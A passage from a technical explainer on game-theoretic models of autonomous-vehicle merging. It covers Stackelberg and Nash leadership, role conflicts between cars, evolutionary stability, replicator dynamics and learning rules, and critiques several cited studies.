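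A mixed commitment is also hard to make credible on a road, because other drivers can't observe a probability directly. *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (2023) studies followers who have to infer the leader's strategy from earlier encounters, and shows that the leader's payoff may then be lower than the theory predicts. In the example above, suppose each merging driver has seen ten encounters and goes if the mainline vehicle sped up in fewer than 1/6 of them. At $r = 1/6$, that happens by chance 48% of the time. The merging driver then goes, and the mainline vehicle's average payoff over all encounters drops from 1.83 to about 0.14. Always speeding up has a payoff of only 1 in theory, but drivers learn it at once, so the vehicle actually gets that payoff. The paper's method therefore penalises randomness in the leader's strategy. Its tests included one with people driving alongside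 an autonomous car in a simulator, where the less random strategies had better returns.

(A planner that speeds up to shut people out is a nuisance and possibly a hazard. If the payoffs reward staying ahead and the planner looks for profitable commitments, this is the sort of thing it can find.)

### The car in front on a race track

Liniger and Lygeros used car racing, where blocking opponents is a goal, to work out how Nash and Stackelberg equilibria are related. The leader is the car that is ahead at the start of the planning period. Each car chooses from a finite set of trajectories, and its payoff is its progress along the track, with a penalty for leaving the track or colliding.

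In one example, the front car makes 0.88 m of progress by driving straight and 0.83 m by moving aside. The car behind makes 0.86 m by driving straight and 0.81 m by going round. They collide if both go straight. The game has two pure Nash equilibria, and in each a different car goes straight while the other moves out of its way. If each car plays its part in the equilibrium it prefers, they crash. The merging game has the same problem, with higher stakes. Liniger and Lygeros add a "rule of the road", under which the cars play the Nash equilibrium that is best for the front car. They prove that the equilibria selected by this rule are exactly the Stackelberg equilibria with the front car as leader, provided that the car behind can avoid the front car's best trajectory.

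The proof relies on a car's progress depending only on its own trajectory, as long as nobody crashes. The leader can then take its best trajectory without considering the follower, and the follower chooses from the trajectories that don't collide with it. Computing the equilibrium also takes little work, because the planner checks for collisions against only one leader trajectory instead of checking every pair.

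The correspondence no longer holds when Liniger and Lygeros add a bonus of 0.5 for being ahead at the end. In their second example, the leader can drive straight and be overtaken, for a payoff of 0.88, or block the rival by taking a slower curve, for 1.35, so the Stackelberg leader blocks. Blocking isn't a Nash equilibrium, because if the rival's choice to stay behind were fixed, the leader would do better by driving straight, for 1.38. (Liniger and Lygeros call the equilibrium in which the leader is overtaken the unique Nash equilibrium, but their payoff table also allows another, in which the leader gets 0.83.) They show that, in general, blocking is a Nash equilibrium of this game only in special cases, so a designer who wants a car to block should use the Stackelberg equilibrium.

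### Who leads at a real merge?

On a race track, the car in front is a natural choice of leader, because the driver behind can see it and is better placed to react. This rule works less well at a merge, where the hard cases are those in which the cars are nearly level and each may calculate that it is in front. The nearest-car rule that Qi and colleagues tested has the same weakness.

Another approach treats whoever starts the interaction as the leader. In Yoo and Langari's model of optional lane changes, the driver who wants to change lanes leads because the others have to respond, whether or not that driver is physically ahead. Their merging model also makes the merging vehicle the leader. Under this approach, a turn signal is a weak attempt to lead because the driver can easily cancel it, while driving halfway over the lane marking is a much more convincing commitment.

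A vehicle that can't stop is the most convincing leader. In the end-of-ramp version of the merging game, Go is the merging vehicle's dominant action. If the mainline vehicle leads, it predicts that going would result in Conflict, so it yields. The outcome is the same whichever vehicle leads, so they don't need to agree on their roles.

Many planners simply assume that their own car is the leader. *A Game-Theoretic Predictive Control Framework with Statistical Collision Avoidance Constraints* (2025), for example, describes an overtaking controller that always plans as if its own car moves first and the other vehicle responds. This assumption fails when two cars with the same software meet, because each expects the other to respond.

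#### Two leaders, two followers

Geary, Ramamoorthy and Gouk (2020), in *Resolving Conflict in Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, simulated what happens when the roles don't match. A parked fire truck forces one car to change lanes, but a second car is alongside in the lane it needs. Each car plans its trajectory for the equilibrium it expects and replans every 0.4 seconds. The table lists the average completion times beside the payoffs the same roles would give in the merging game. Failed runs were counted as taking 10 seconds, the time limit.

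| Merging or lane-changing car | Other car | Actions | Merging game payoffs | Average time in Geary and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Follower | Go, Yield | 2, 0 | 6.25 s |
| Follower | Leader | Yield, Go | 0, 2 | 4.87 s |
| Leader | Leader | Go, Go | −10, −10 | 9.89 s |
| Follower | Follower | Yield, Yield | −1, −1 | 10.0 s |

Almost every run fails when both cars act as leader, and neither car completes its manoeuvre when both act as follower. Replanning doesn't fix this, because each car updates its path but not its role. Even with one leader and one follower, the cars can collide if the lane-changing car tries to merge in front of a car that started ahead of it.

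Kataria and colleagues tried the same combinations at an intersection with physical one-tenth-scale cars. With one leader and one follower, the leader went and the follower yielded. Two followers both stopped, as did two cars running a Nash controller from symmetric starting positions. Two leaders collided. The paper contrasts this crash with a simulation in which one of the two leaders gave way, and attributes the difference to noisy estimates of position and speed. But the closest approach reported for that simulation is 2.3 cm between the cars' *centres*, and cars of that scale are tens of centimetres long, so the simulated leaders probably crashed as well.

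An assigned leader may still yield, because the collision term in these controllers can outweigh the role. A leader sometimes yielded when the other car was closer to the intersection, and it also yielded to a car that held a constant speed and didn't react to it. The leader role helped when the other car approached fast and then braked. The leader went ahead, while the follower and the Nash controller stayed where they were.

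#### Agreeing on the roles

Geary and colleagues suggest two ways out. Either the cars negotiate their roles beforehand, which requires communication, or the designer shapes the payoffs so that both role assignments lead to the same equilibrium. They do the second with altruism, giving each driver the payoff

$$r_i^* = (1 - \alpha_i)\, r_i + \alpha_i\, r_{-i}$$

where $r_i$ is the driver's own payoff, $r_{-i}$ the other's, and $\alpha_i$ runs from 0 (selfish) to 1 (selfless). In the merging game, a driver gets $2(1-\alpha_i)$ from going first and $2\alpha_i$ from letting the other go first, so it prefers to go first if $\alpha_i$ is below one half. If one driver is below and the other above, they agree on the order whoever leads. If both are below, each wants to go first, and if both are above, each insists on "after you". Half of all possible pairs therefore still disagree, and simply making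 every car kinder wouldn't fix that. Geary and colleagues propose a refinement in which each driver also allows for the other's altruism, and prove that it is less prone to such disagreements for reasonable payoffs. It assumes that both drivers know the true payoffs and both altruism values, which is a lot to ask of strangers.

More recent work tries to infer the roles from the way the cars are moving. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *TSC*, train a group of vehicles to do this without communicating, on the grounds that a single order for all the traffic becomes unmanageable as the road fills up. Their method looks at whether two cars' future paths are about to cross sideways, as strands do in a braid. From car $i$'s point of view it computes a distance $d_{i \leftarrow j}$, which is small when the sideways gap to car $j$ is about to close and change sign. It computes $d_{j \leftarrow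 i}$ in the same way from the other car's point of view and turns the pair into a probability that $j$ has priority:

$$p_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{e^{-d_{i \leftarrow j}/\tau}}{e^{-d_{i \leftarrow j}/\tau} + e^{-d_{j \leftarrow i}/\tau}}$$

The constant $\tau$ sets how sharply the probability responds to the distances. With $\tau = 1$ and distances of 0.5 and 1.5, car $j$ has priority with probability 0.73. The future paths are available only in training, so on the road a neural network estimates the priorities from what each car can sense. A follower then predicts the leader's action before choosing its own. The same car can lead one neighbour and follow another, and the roles can change from moment to moment.

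In four simulated dense-traffic scenarios, this led to fewer collisions than the other learning methods Zhang and colleagues tried, but all the cars had trained together and shared the same network. The two probabilities for a pair add up to 1 in the training data. On the road, each car makes its own estimate, and the two estimates may not agree if the cars see the scene differently or run different software. If vehicles keep learning, the one that adapts more slowly may also become the leader in practice, even though nobody assigned it that role.

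### Planning around a driver who reacts

Yoo and Langari's merging model extends the Stackelberg model of highway driving they had developed by 2012. The merging vehicle weighs the space ahead of it against the penalties for moving and for staying. The penalty for staying is $D + vT - d_e$, where $D$ is the room a lane change needs, $v$ is the vehicle's speed, $T$ is a prediction time that is shorter for aggressive drivers, and $d_e$ is the distance to the end of the lane. At 20 m/s, with $D = 10$ m and $T = 2$ s, the penalty is −70 with 120 m of lane left and 30 with 20 m left. If merging immediately isn't worthwhile, the vehicle solves the game again for positions it could reach by speeding up or slowing down, possibly against a different mainline car.

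In one simulated merge, aggressive and normal drivers overtook the competing car and merged ahead of it, while a cautious driver dropped back and merged last. The mainline cars in that test kept to preset speeds, so none of them behaved like a follower. In a second test, the mainline car had its own decision model, and Yoo and Langari measured how much distance it lost by slowing down. A very cautious mainline car lost the least distance when the merging driver was normally aggressive and more when that driver was very timid or very aggressive, which suggests that hesitant merging can also hold up traffic.

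By 2016, Sadigh and colleagues had extended the idea from named manoeuvres to continuous trajectories. Geary and colleagues describe a planner that learns a reward function from human driving, then chooses actions based on how a person with those rewards would react. A car planning this way can start to move over to find out whether the driver in the next lane will make room.

Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, objected that this treats the human as a pure follower. It assumes that the driver knows the car's whole future path and accommodates it without trying to influence it. They warn that the resulting car can be too aggressive. In their own planner, the car commits for only one time step. The human responds to the car's current action, and then both choose again. Solving such a game for realistic vehicles takes a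 lot of computation, so they split the problem in two. A strategic planner solves the game several seconds ahead with simplified vehicle physics. A tactical planner works out the detailed path over less than a second, using the strategic result to judge where that path should end. In a simulated overtaking manoeuvre, the car first closes up behind a slower driver to encourage them to move over, and changes lanes itself if they don't.

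#### What if the leader is wrong about the follower?

A leader can choose badly if it mispredicts how the follower will respond. Suppose a merging vehicle commits to Go because it expects the mainline driver to yield. If the driver yields with probability $p$, going is worth $2p - 10(1-p) = 12p - 10$, and yielding is worth 0, provided the driver then goes. The leader should therefore go only if $p$ is above 5/6, or 83%. (The threshold was 77% when the players chose simultaneously, because a driver who can't see the merging vehicle yield may yield as well.) A planner that assumes a perfect best response sets $p$ to 1, so it goes whatever the real probability is. Lin and Tian note that one planner with the merging vehicle as leader was efficient in simulation but depends on a reliable model of how followers respond. Yoo and Langari acknowledge that the other driver may be considering factors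 unknown to the leader.

Fisac and colleagues offer a partial answer by letting the follower make mistakes. In their tests, the human chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q}$, where $Q$ is the value of that action to the human. In the merging game, if the merging vehicle goes, the mainline driver gets 0 for yielding and −10 for not yielding, and so yields more than 99.99% of the time. If every payoff to that driver were a tenth as large, a driver who always chose the best response would still yield, but the noisy driver would yield only 73% of the time. Going would then be worth about −1.2 to the merging vehicle and yielding about −0.4, so it would yield. Modelling the noise makes the leader cautious when the follower has little at stake, but it doesn't help if the designer has the follower's payoffs badly wrong.

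The leader could instead learn them. In *Active Altruism Learning and Information Sufficiency for Autonomous Driving* (2021), the leader keeps a range of beliefs about how altruistic the follower is, and chooses the action with the best expected reward across that range. Watching how the follower responds narrows the range, but the learning can stall. Suppose a merging vehicle thinks there is an 80% chance that the mainline driver would yield. That is below the 83% needed to go first, so the merging vehicle yields and the mainline driver goes. Both a stubborn driver and an accommodating one would go once the merging vehicle yields, so it has learned nothing and will yield again the next time. The paper proposes choosing some actions for the information they provide. At a merge, this might mean edging towards the lane marking and watching what the other car does.

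### Leaving all the avoidance to the follower

In an open-loop Stackelberg game, where each vehicle fixes its whole schedule of controls in advance, the leader can sometimes ignore the other vehicles. Le Cleac'h and colleagues chose Nash equilibrium for ALGAMES for this reason. If each car's cost depends only on its own path and the cars interact only through the rule against colliding, the leader can take its preferred path and leave the follower to avoid a collision. In their example, a slow car cuts in front of a fast one simply because it is the leader.

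The same thing happens with the two cars that need 10 more metres between them, where the front car moves up $a$ metres and the rear car drops back $b$. If the front car commits first, it chooses $a = 0$ and the rear car has to drop back the full 10 metres. If the rear car commits first, the front car has to move up 10 metres instead. These two outcomes are the most uneven of the game's generalized Nash equilibria, whereas ALGAMES picks the even split.

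The leader must take the follower's physical limits into account. If the rear car can drop back only 6 metres, a front car acting as leader must move up 4. Liniger and Lygeros find the same in racing, where a leader whose payoff accounts for collisions gives up its best trajectory if the follower would have no safe response. This prevents a crash as long as the leader knows the follower's limits, but the leader can still force the follower into emergency braking.

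A designer can make the leader more considerate by adding part of the follower's cost to the leader's. If the front car minimises $\tfrac{1}{2}a^2 + \tfrac{w}{2}b^2$, it moves up $10w/(1+w)$ metres, which is 2 metres at $w = 0.25$ and the even split of 5 metres at $w = 1$. Fisac and colleagues similarly note that how aggressively their planner drives depends on the objective the designer gives it.

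The other reply is to use feedback strategies, so that the follower can respond to each move and the leader must plan for those responses. Le Cleac'h and colleagues accept that the planner of Fisac and colleagues seems to capture the interaction properly, but they object that the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of variables needed to describe the traffic. Fisac and colleagues demonstrated the planner with only two vehicles.

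## Evolutionary stability: which behaviour lasts in a population

Nash and Stackelberg planners choose an action by reasoning about the other vehicle's payoffs. Most people on a ramp instead merge as they always have, copy what seems to work for others, and drop habits that have frightened them. Evolutionary game theory studies which of these habits last.

### Resisting a rare alternative

An evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) is one that, once common in a population, does better than any rare alternative that appears. The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the idea in 1972, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) credits his 1973 paper with George Price for making it widely known. Write $\pi(a|b)$ for the payoff from playing $a$ against $b$. A strategy $\sigma$ is an ESS if, for every other strategy $\mu$, either

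$$\pi(\sigma|\sigma) > \pi(\mu|\sigma)$$

or

$$\pi(\sigma|\sigma) = \pi(\mu|\sigma) \quad \text{and} \quad \pi(\sigma|\mu) > \pi(\mu|\mu)$$

While $\mu$ is rare, nearly all encounters are with players of $\sigma$, so each strategy's success depends mainly on how well it does against $\sigma$. If the two do equally well against $\sigma$, then $\sigma$ must do better than $\mu$ in the occasional encounters with $\mu$ to last.

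In the merging game, always going fails this test. In a population where everyone goes, each car gets −10, and a rare car that yields gets 0. Always yielding fails too, because everyone gets −1 and a rare car that goes gets 2. That leaves the mixed equilibrium, in which each car goes with probability 3/13. Against that population every strategy gets −10/13, so there is a tie, and the result depends on meetings with the newcomers. If they go with probability $m$, then

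$$\pi(\sigma|\mu) - \pi(\mu|\mu) = \left(\tfrac{3}{13} - m\right)(3 - 13m) = 13\left(\tfrac{3}{13} - m\right)^2$$

This is positive for every $m$ other than 3/13, so the mixture is an ESS. For example, if a few cars that always yield appear, going becomes slightly better than yielding, which favours the incumbents because only they ever go.

Every ESS is a Nash equilibrium when the whole population plays it, but many Nash equilibria are not ESSs. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) add in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* that a strategy is an ESS only relative to a specified set of alternatives. The calculation above covers cars that go or yield, but not a car that edges forward and backs off if challenged.

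### The replicator equation

The ESS conditions don't describe how a population would reach such a state. Taylor and Jonker supplied an equation for that in 1978, now known as the replicator dynamics. If $x_i$ is the share of the population using strategy $i$, $f_i$ its average payoff and $\bar f$ the average over the whole population, then

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar f)$$

A strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. (Some versions also divide by $\bar f$, which changes the speed but not the direction, provided that $\bar f$ is positive.)

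Suppose all the cars belong to one population and can't tell which of them is merging. If a share $x$ of them goes, Go is worth $2 - 12x$ and Yield is worth $x - 1$, and the equation becomes

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)(3-13x)$$

When 5% of cars go, they average a payoff of 1.4 and the rest average −0.95, so going becomes more common. When half of them go, they average −4 and the rest average −0.5, so going becomes less common. From any starting mixture, the share of cars that go settles at 3/13. Conflict then happens in 5.3% of encounters, as in the mixed Nash equilibrium.

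In the equation, each car always goes or always yields, whereas the ESS describes a car that randomises. Maynard Smith and Parker allow both readings. The conflict rate is the same whether every car goes 23% of the time or 23% of cars always go, as long as cars meet at random.

The replicator equation also applies when behaviour spreads by imitation rather than by births and deaths, as in a result by Schlag (1998) described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Each driver occasionally picks another at random, compares payoffs and, if the other did better, switches to the other's behaviour with a probability proportional to the difference. If a share $x$ of drivers go and $1-x$ yield, a yielding driver has probability $x$ of picking one who goes. Drivers therefore switch to going at a rate proportional to $x(1-x)$ times the difference in payoffs, which is the replicator equation.

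### Fleets, software versions and habits

On a road, several things could play the part of a species, and each would evolve at its own pace.

| What varies | What could count as fitness | One generation |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers' habits | Time saved and scares avoided, as drivers remember them | The months or years a habit takes to change |
| Versions of one company's software | The measures the company uses to decide which version to keep | One release |
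| Driving styles of competing fleets | Sales, or passengers who come back | Several years |

The analogy works best for drivers' habits. *Heterogeneous responsiveness to environmental stimuli* points out that an ESS presupposes an infinite population from which new players are repeatedly and independently drawn. A company that updates its whole fleet overnight doesn't fit that assumption. It can also introduce a behaviour that no car on the road has yet, which imitation can't do. If three companies supplied most of the automated cars, their engineers would be playing a game against each other, and Nash or Stackelberg equilibrium might describe that game better than an ESS.

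Evolution also acts over many encounters, so the share of drivers who go doesn't change during a merge, which takes about ten seconds. In that time, a planner can use evolutionary theory only to forecast how likely a mainline driver is to go. If 15% of mainline drivers on this road go, which is below the threshold of 3/13 (about 23%), the merging vehicle should go. This is a best response to local habits, which may still be changing.

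Fitness is also a problem, because habits spread according to the payoffs that people notice, and those may leave out most of the danger. The payoff of −10 for Conflict includes the chance of a crash, but most drivers have never crashed at a merge, so they can't learn from experience how bad a crash is. If Conflict is worth $-c$, the share of cars that go settles at $3/(c+3)$. If most conflicts end in hard braking, and drivers count this as a loss of only 1, then 75% of cars end up going and 56% of encounters are conflicts.

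### When the roles are visible

At a real merge everyone can see which car is on the ramp. Let $x$ be the share of merging vehicles that go and $y$ the share of mainline vehicles that go. Each group meets only the other, so

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)(3-13y) \qquad\qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = y(1-y)(3-13x)$$

These can be the same cars on different days, if drivers' habits when merging change independently of their habits when another car merges in front of them. *Symmetric Decomposition of Asymmetric Games* notes that the single-population equation applies only to symmetric games, so each role needs its own equation if the payoffs differ by role.

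To find out which states last, take the Jacobian, the matrix that shows how each rate of change responds to a small change in each share:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} (1-2x)(3-13y) & -13x(1-x) \\ -13y(1-y) & (1-2y)(3-13x) \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are the rates at which small disturbances grow, if positive, or die away, if negative.

| State $(x, y)$ | Behaviour | Eigenvalues | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
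| (0, 0) | Everyone yields | 3, 3 | Unstable |
| (1, 1) | Everyone goes | 10, 10 | Unstable |
| (3/13, 3/13) | Both groups mix | 30/13, −30/13 | Saddle |
| (1, 0) | Merging vehicles go first | −3, −10 | Stable |
| (0, 1) | Mainline vehicles go first | −10, −3 | Stable |

The mixed equilibrium, which was the only stable state in the single population, has become a saddle. If both shares rise slightly above 3/13 by the same amount, they fall back. If one rises and the other falls, the difference between them grows, increasing a hundredfold in about two units of time. Only the two conventions are stable. (A convention is a stable pattern in which the vehicle's role, not its payoff, decides who goes first.)

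The line $x = y$ divides the starting points that lead to one convention from those that lead to the other. On the line, the two equations are identical, so the shares stay equal and move to 3/13 as before. Off the line, it helps to compare the odds of going in each group:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left[\ln\frac{x}{1-x} - \ln\frac{y}{1-y}\right] = (3-13y) - (3-13x) = 13(x-y)$$

The group that goes more often therefore increases its lead, however small that lead is at first. Suppose 60% of merging vehicles and 50% of mainline vehicles go at first. Both shares fall, because going is worse than yielding when so many vehicles in the other group go, but the mainline share falls faster. Once it drops below 3/13, going becomes the better choice for merging vehicles, and their share rises until they all go and all the mainline vehicles yield. If the starting shares were swapped, the mainline vehicles would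 all go and the merging vehicles would all yield. The payoffs don't determine which convention a road has, so an observer would need to know the road's history to explain it.

People in a laboratory behave much like this. In *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011) had people play Hawk-Dove, the biologists' version of Chicken, in 120-second periods with payoffs accumulating continuously. When everyone belonged to one population, play converged closely to the mixed equilibrium. When the same people were split into two populations and matched with players from the other one, they moved clearly towards a pure equilibrium in which one side did much better. The payoff table was the same each time, so the matching must have made the difference. However, the players adjusted to each other from moment to moment, much faster than a driving habit spreads.

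#### Between one population and two

Automated fleets could fall in between. Suppose there are two fleets of equal size, each with its own probability of going, and cars can't tell which fleet another car belongs to. A share $w$ of each car's encounters is with its own fleet. If $w$ is above one half, both fleets settle at a 3/13 probability of going. If $w$ is below 3/13, one fleet ends up always going and the other always yielding. Between these values, one fleet always yields and the other goes with probability $3/(13w)$, which is 77% at $w = 0.3$. *Equilibrium selection with coupled populations in hawk-dove games* describes three such regions for Hawk-Dove, one of which doesn't appear in the usual models with one or two populations. Its continuous-time experiment largely confirmed the theory.

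### Why visible roles rule out mixing

The merging game falls under a general theorem. Selten proved that an ESS must be pure and strict if two opponents always have different roles, such as owner and intruder. Strict means that a player who changes its action in either role does worse. The proof is in *A Note on Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Asymmetric Animal Conflicts* (Selten, 1988), which first appeared in 1980.

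Geritz (2011), in *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, gives a short proof that a mixed equilibrium can't be an ESS when drivers have distinct roles. A strategy now specifies an action for each role, such as "go if merging, yield if on the mainline". Suppose a population has settled on some strategy, and a mainline driver could do equally well with a different action. A mutant that differs only in this action ties with everyone else, so stability depends on what happens when mutants meet. One of the two must be the merging vehicle, and in that role it behaves like everyone else, so the mainline mutant gets the same payoff as it would against an ordinary driver. In the single population, the mixture was stable because mutants were penalised for meeting each other, but here there is no such penalty. An ESS therefore can't contain the kind of tie found in every mixed equilibrium.

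The convention "merging vehicle goes first" easily meets the condition for evolutionary stability. In a population that follows it, a driver who does the same gets 2 when merging and 0 on the mainline, for an average of 1 if both roles are equally common. The average is −0.5 for a driver who always yields, −1.3 for one who ignores the roles and goes with probability 3/13, −4 for one who always goes, and −5.5 for one who follows the opposite convention.

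A role can coordinate behaviour as a traffic light does, without anyone having to install a signal. In a correlated equilibrium, players act on a shared signal. *Strict and Symmetric Correlated Equilibria Are the Distributions of the ESS's* shows that when roles don't affect payoffs, the possible ESSs correspond exactly to the strict and symmetric correlated equilibria of the underlying game.

#### Common-sense and paradoxical conventions

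A convention can be stable even if it looks absurd. Geritz repeats Maynard Smith's example of a social spider that, when driven from its hole, flees into a neighbour's web. The neighbour then flees to another web, and so on through the colony. Both this convention and its much more common opposite, in which owners keep what they have, can be stable.

When one side has more to lose, Maynard Smith and Parker expect the "common-sense" convention, which favours that side, to evolve. They show that in a contest where the more persistent animal wins, a population that starts by ignoring the difference evolves towards this convention, although the opposite, "paradoxical" convention would also be stable.

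The same reasoning explains an odd result in the Nash analysis. When the merging vehicle was running out of road, so that yielding to a car that goes was worth −5 to it, mainline vehicles went *more* often in the mixed equilibrium, 3/8 of the time instead of 3/13. With visible roles, that mixture is a saddle point, and raising the mainline share there enlarges the set of starting points from which the population settles on merging vehicles going first. For example, if 30% of each group goes at the start, the population now moves to that convention, even though neither group has a lead. Mainline drivers end up yielding, as one would expect them to do for a car that is running out of road. If yielding is worth −12 to the merging vehicle, going is its dominant action, and the only stable convention is for it to go first.

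#### Conventions that always favour the same cars

Merging vehicles become mainline vehicles a few seconds later, so each driver benefits from either convention some of the time. By contrast, a rule that automated cars yield to human drivers would always favour the human drivers. Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, argues that animals won't respect a rule that always puts them on the losing side if the contests decide most of their reproductive success, because they have nothing to lose by fighting.

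A single merge matters much less than a territory, and Grafen accepts that conventions can settle minor disputes. An automated car that yields and merges three seconds later loses almost nothing. But if every human driver knew that it would yield, it might not get a chance to merge from a busy ramp before the lane ended. If yielding became worse for the car than Conflict, its designers would have a reason to abandon the rule.

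#### Mistaken roles

Selten's theorem allows for incomplete information about the opponent's role, but it requires that two opponents never have the same role. Cars following the rule "whoever is ahead goes first" can break this condition if both believe they are ahead. Maynard Smith and Parker found that animals with imperfect information about such differences in role sometimes escalate.

Suppose two cars are nearly level and each independently misjudges which is ahead 5% of the time. Both then think they are ahead in 4.75% of encounters, which is almost the conflict rate of the mixed equilibrium. A car still does best to act on its own judgement until the error rate reaches about 13%. At that point, 11.5% of encounters end in Conflict, twice the rate in the mixed equilibrium, although the cars' average payoffs are higher because they seldom both yield. Ramp and mainline are much harder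 to confuse than ahead and behind, so they make a safer basis for a convention.

### When no strategy is stable

Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium if players can randomise, but some games, such as Rock-Paper-Scissors, have no ESS. The only equilibrium in Rock-Paper-Scissors is to play each action a third of the time. A player who always plays Rock does as well as this mixture, both against the mixture and against other Rock players, so selection does not remove Rock from the population.

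In games with visible roles, a single tie in payoffs can prevent a convention from being an ESS. Suppose traffic is so close behind both vehicles that yielding to a car that goes has the same payoff as Conflict, −10. Going and yielding are then equally good for a driver whenever the other vehicle goes, so none of the pure equilibria is strict and the game has no ESS. Geritz finds the same in Hawk-Dove when the value of winning equals the cost of injury. If the cars couldn't see their roles, always going would be an ESS here, because it does better than yielding against a car that yields.

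An ESS can also be missing when one side wants to match the other and the other wants to avoid a match, as with the car trying to shake off a pursuer. The only equilibrium is mixed and the roles are visible, so by Selten's theorem there is no ESS. Under the replicator equation, the two populations keep circling the mixture without approaching it, though random experimentation can change these paths.

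### What evolution adds to Nash equilibrium

The merging game has three Nash equilibria. Evolution leads to the mixture if drivers can't see the roles, and to one of the two conventions if they can. It also explains how strangers could come to share a rule without anyone calculating or announcing it, which neither Nash nor Stackelberg equilibrium does.

An evolutionarily stable convention isn't necessarily efficient. Suppose every mainline vehicle is the loaded truck from the Nash example, which loses 4 by yielding, so that the combined payoff is higher if the truck goes first. The convention that the truck goes first and the convention that the merging car goes first are both still stable. If more than a third of the merging cars and fewer than 3/13 of the trucks initially go, the population is certain to end up with the merging car going first, which is the worse convention. No single driver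 can then improve the outcome by behaving differently.

Selection does not favour safety either. In the population without visible roles, suppose better brakes make conflicts less harmful, raising the payoff of Conflict from −10 to −3. The share of cars that go then rises to one half, and a quarter of encounters are conflicts. Each car's average loss from conflicts increases from 0.53 to 0.75 per encounter. Its average payoff overall still improves, from −0.77 to −0.5, because cars waste less time in encounters where both yield. Whether this is a real improvement depends on whether the payoffs count injuries properly.

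### Human-driven and automated cars in four pairings

*Modeling of lane-changing behaviors of human-machine co-driving vehicles* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the replicator equation to real traffic data. One vehicle chooses whether to change lanes, and the vehicle behind the gap it would enter chooses whether to give way. Each vehicle can be human-driven or automated, which makes four pairings.

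Each payoff adds up standardised terms for safety, efficiency and comfort. The safety term is the time to collision, which is the distance between the vehicles divided by their difference in speed. Efficiency depends on the time needed to regain the desired speed, and comfort depends on acceleration. Human drivers also get a fatigue penalty based on how quickly their acceleration changes, and automated vehicles get an energy term based on engine power relative to weight. As defined, the safety payoff for changing lanes in front of a vehicle that won't give way falls as the time to collision increases, when it should rise. The energy term depends on what the other vehicle does, so it gives a car no direct reason to prefer either of its own actions.

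Let $p$ be the share of lane changers that change lanes and $q$ the share of target vehicles that give way. The signs of four payoff differences determine which states are stable. Two compare changing lanes with staying in lane, when the target vehicle gives way and when it doesn't. The other two compare giving way with not giving way, when the lane changer changes lanes and when it doesn't. These signs can combine in 16 ways. In two of them, no state is stable, because one vehicle gets a higher payoff by matching the other's choice, while the other gets a higher payoff by avoiding a match.

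Yao and colleagues estimated the payoffs from 500 lane changes, filmed by drone where a ramp joins an urban expressway. All four pairings had the structure of the merging game. Changing lanes gives the higher payoff only if the other vehicle gives way, and giving way gives the higher payoff only if the other vehicle changes lanes. Two conventions are therefore stable. Either everyone in the first role changes lanes and everyone in the second gives way, or nobody does either. The mixed equilibrium marks the thresholds between them.

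| Lane changer | Target vehicle | Share that must change before giving way pays | Share that must give way before changing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 87% | 59% |
| Human | Automated | 72% | 59% |
| Automated | Human | 87% | 88% |
| Automated | Automated | 72% | 88% |

In this model, an automated lane changer is harder to persuade than a human one, while an automated target vehicle gives way more readily. Yao and colleagues call the mixed point a centre, which populations would circle, but their Jacobian shows that it is a saddle. A population near a saddle instead moves away towards one of the conventions.

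They also conclude that the dangerous combination, in which one vehicle changes lanes and the other doesn't give way, never becomes stable in the long run. This holds for the payoffs they estimated, but the combination is stable in four of their 16 situations. In those four, the lane changer would rather change lanes even if the other vehicle won't give way, and the other vehicle would rather not give way even if the lane changer moves over. A ramp that ends in a wall could produce these preferences.

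The comparison between human drivers and automated vehicles is weaker still. Yao and colleagues report that pairs of automated vehicles follow the most stable paths and that human drivers adjust their strategies more often, which they attribute to experience and psychology. However, they don't report any automated vehicles in the footage. The pairings differ only in whether each vehicle's formula includes the fatigue term or the energy term, so the result reflects those two formulas, not observed behaviour of automated vehicles.

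The time scale is also doubtful. In their simulations, the shares approach a stable state within about 20 to 50 seconds, which is far too fast for habits to spread and longer than most merges take. They nevertheless propose that a vehicle use the result to decide what to do. If both conventions are stable, the vehicle would pick the one with the higher total payoff. This is a rule for choosing between equilibria and has nothing to do with evolution. With the estimated payoffs, it selects the convention of not changing lanes and not giving way. The cars in the footage were on a ramp and had to merge, so following the rule would only have postponed the merge.

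## How learning vehicles reach an equilibrium or fail to

Nash equilibrium, Stackelberg equilibrium and evolutionary stability are solution concepts, each of which sets a condition for an outcome to meet. A learning rule specifies what a vehicle, or the company that updates its software, does next given what has happened so far. An outcome can meet the condition even though no plausible learning rule leads to it. In the merging game, vehicles with identical payoffs can end up in either convention, reach the 3/13 mixture or cycle without ever settling, depending on how they learn.

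### Best responses, together or in turn

In best-response iteration, each vehicle plays the best response to the other's last move. If both vehicles went last time, both now yield, then both go, and they keep alternating forever. Each vehicle's average payoff is −5.5 per encounter, which is worse than in any of the game's equilibria.

If the vehicles instead revise their actions in turn, they reach an equilibrium. After both have gone, the first to revise yields and the other has no reason to change. After both have yielded, the first to revise goes and the other keeps yielding. The order of revision therefore determines which vehicle goes and which yields.

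Turn-taking works because the merging game is a potential game. A potential game has a single function $\Phi$ that rises or falls by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes its action. In the merging game, $\Phi$ is 0 if both vehicles yield, 3 if exactly one goes and −7 if both go. When the vehicles revise in turn, each revision raises $\Phi$. This can't continue forever in a finite game, so the vehicles must stop where neither can gain by changing its action alone. This guarantee doesn't hold when both revise at once. If both switch from yielding to going, $\Phi$ falls from 0 to −7, although either vehicle would have gained 3 by going alone.

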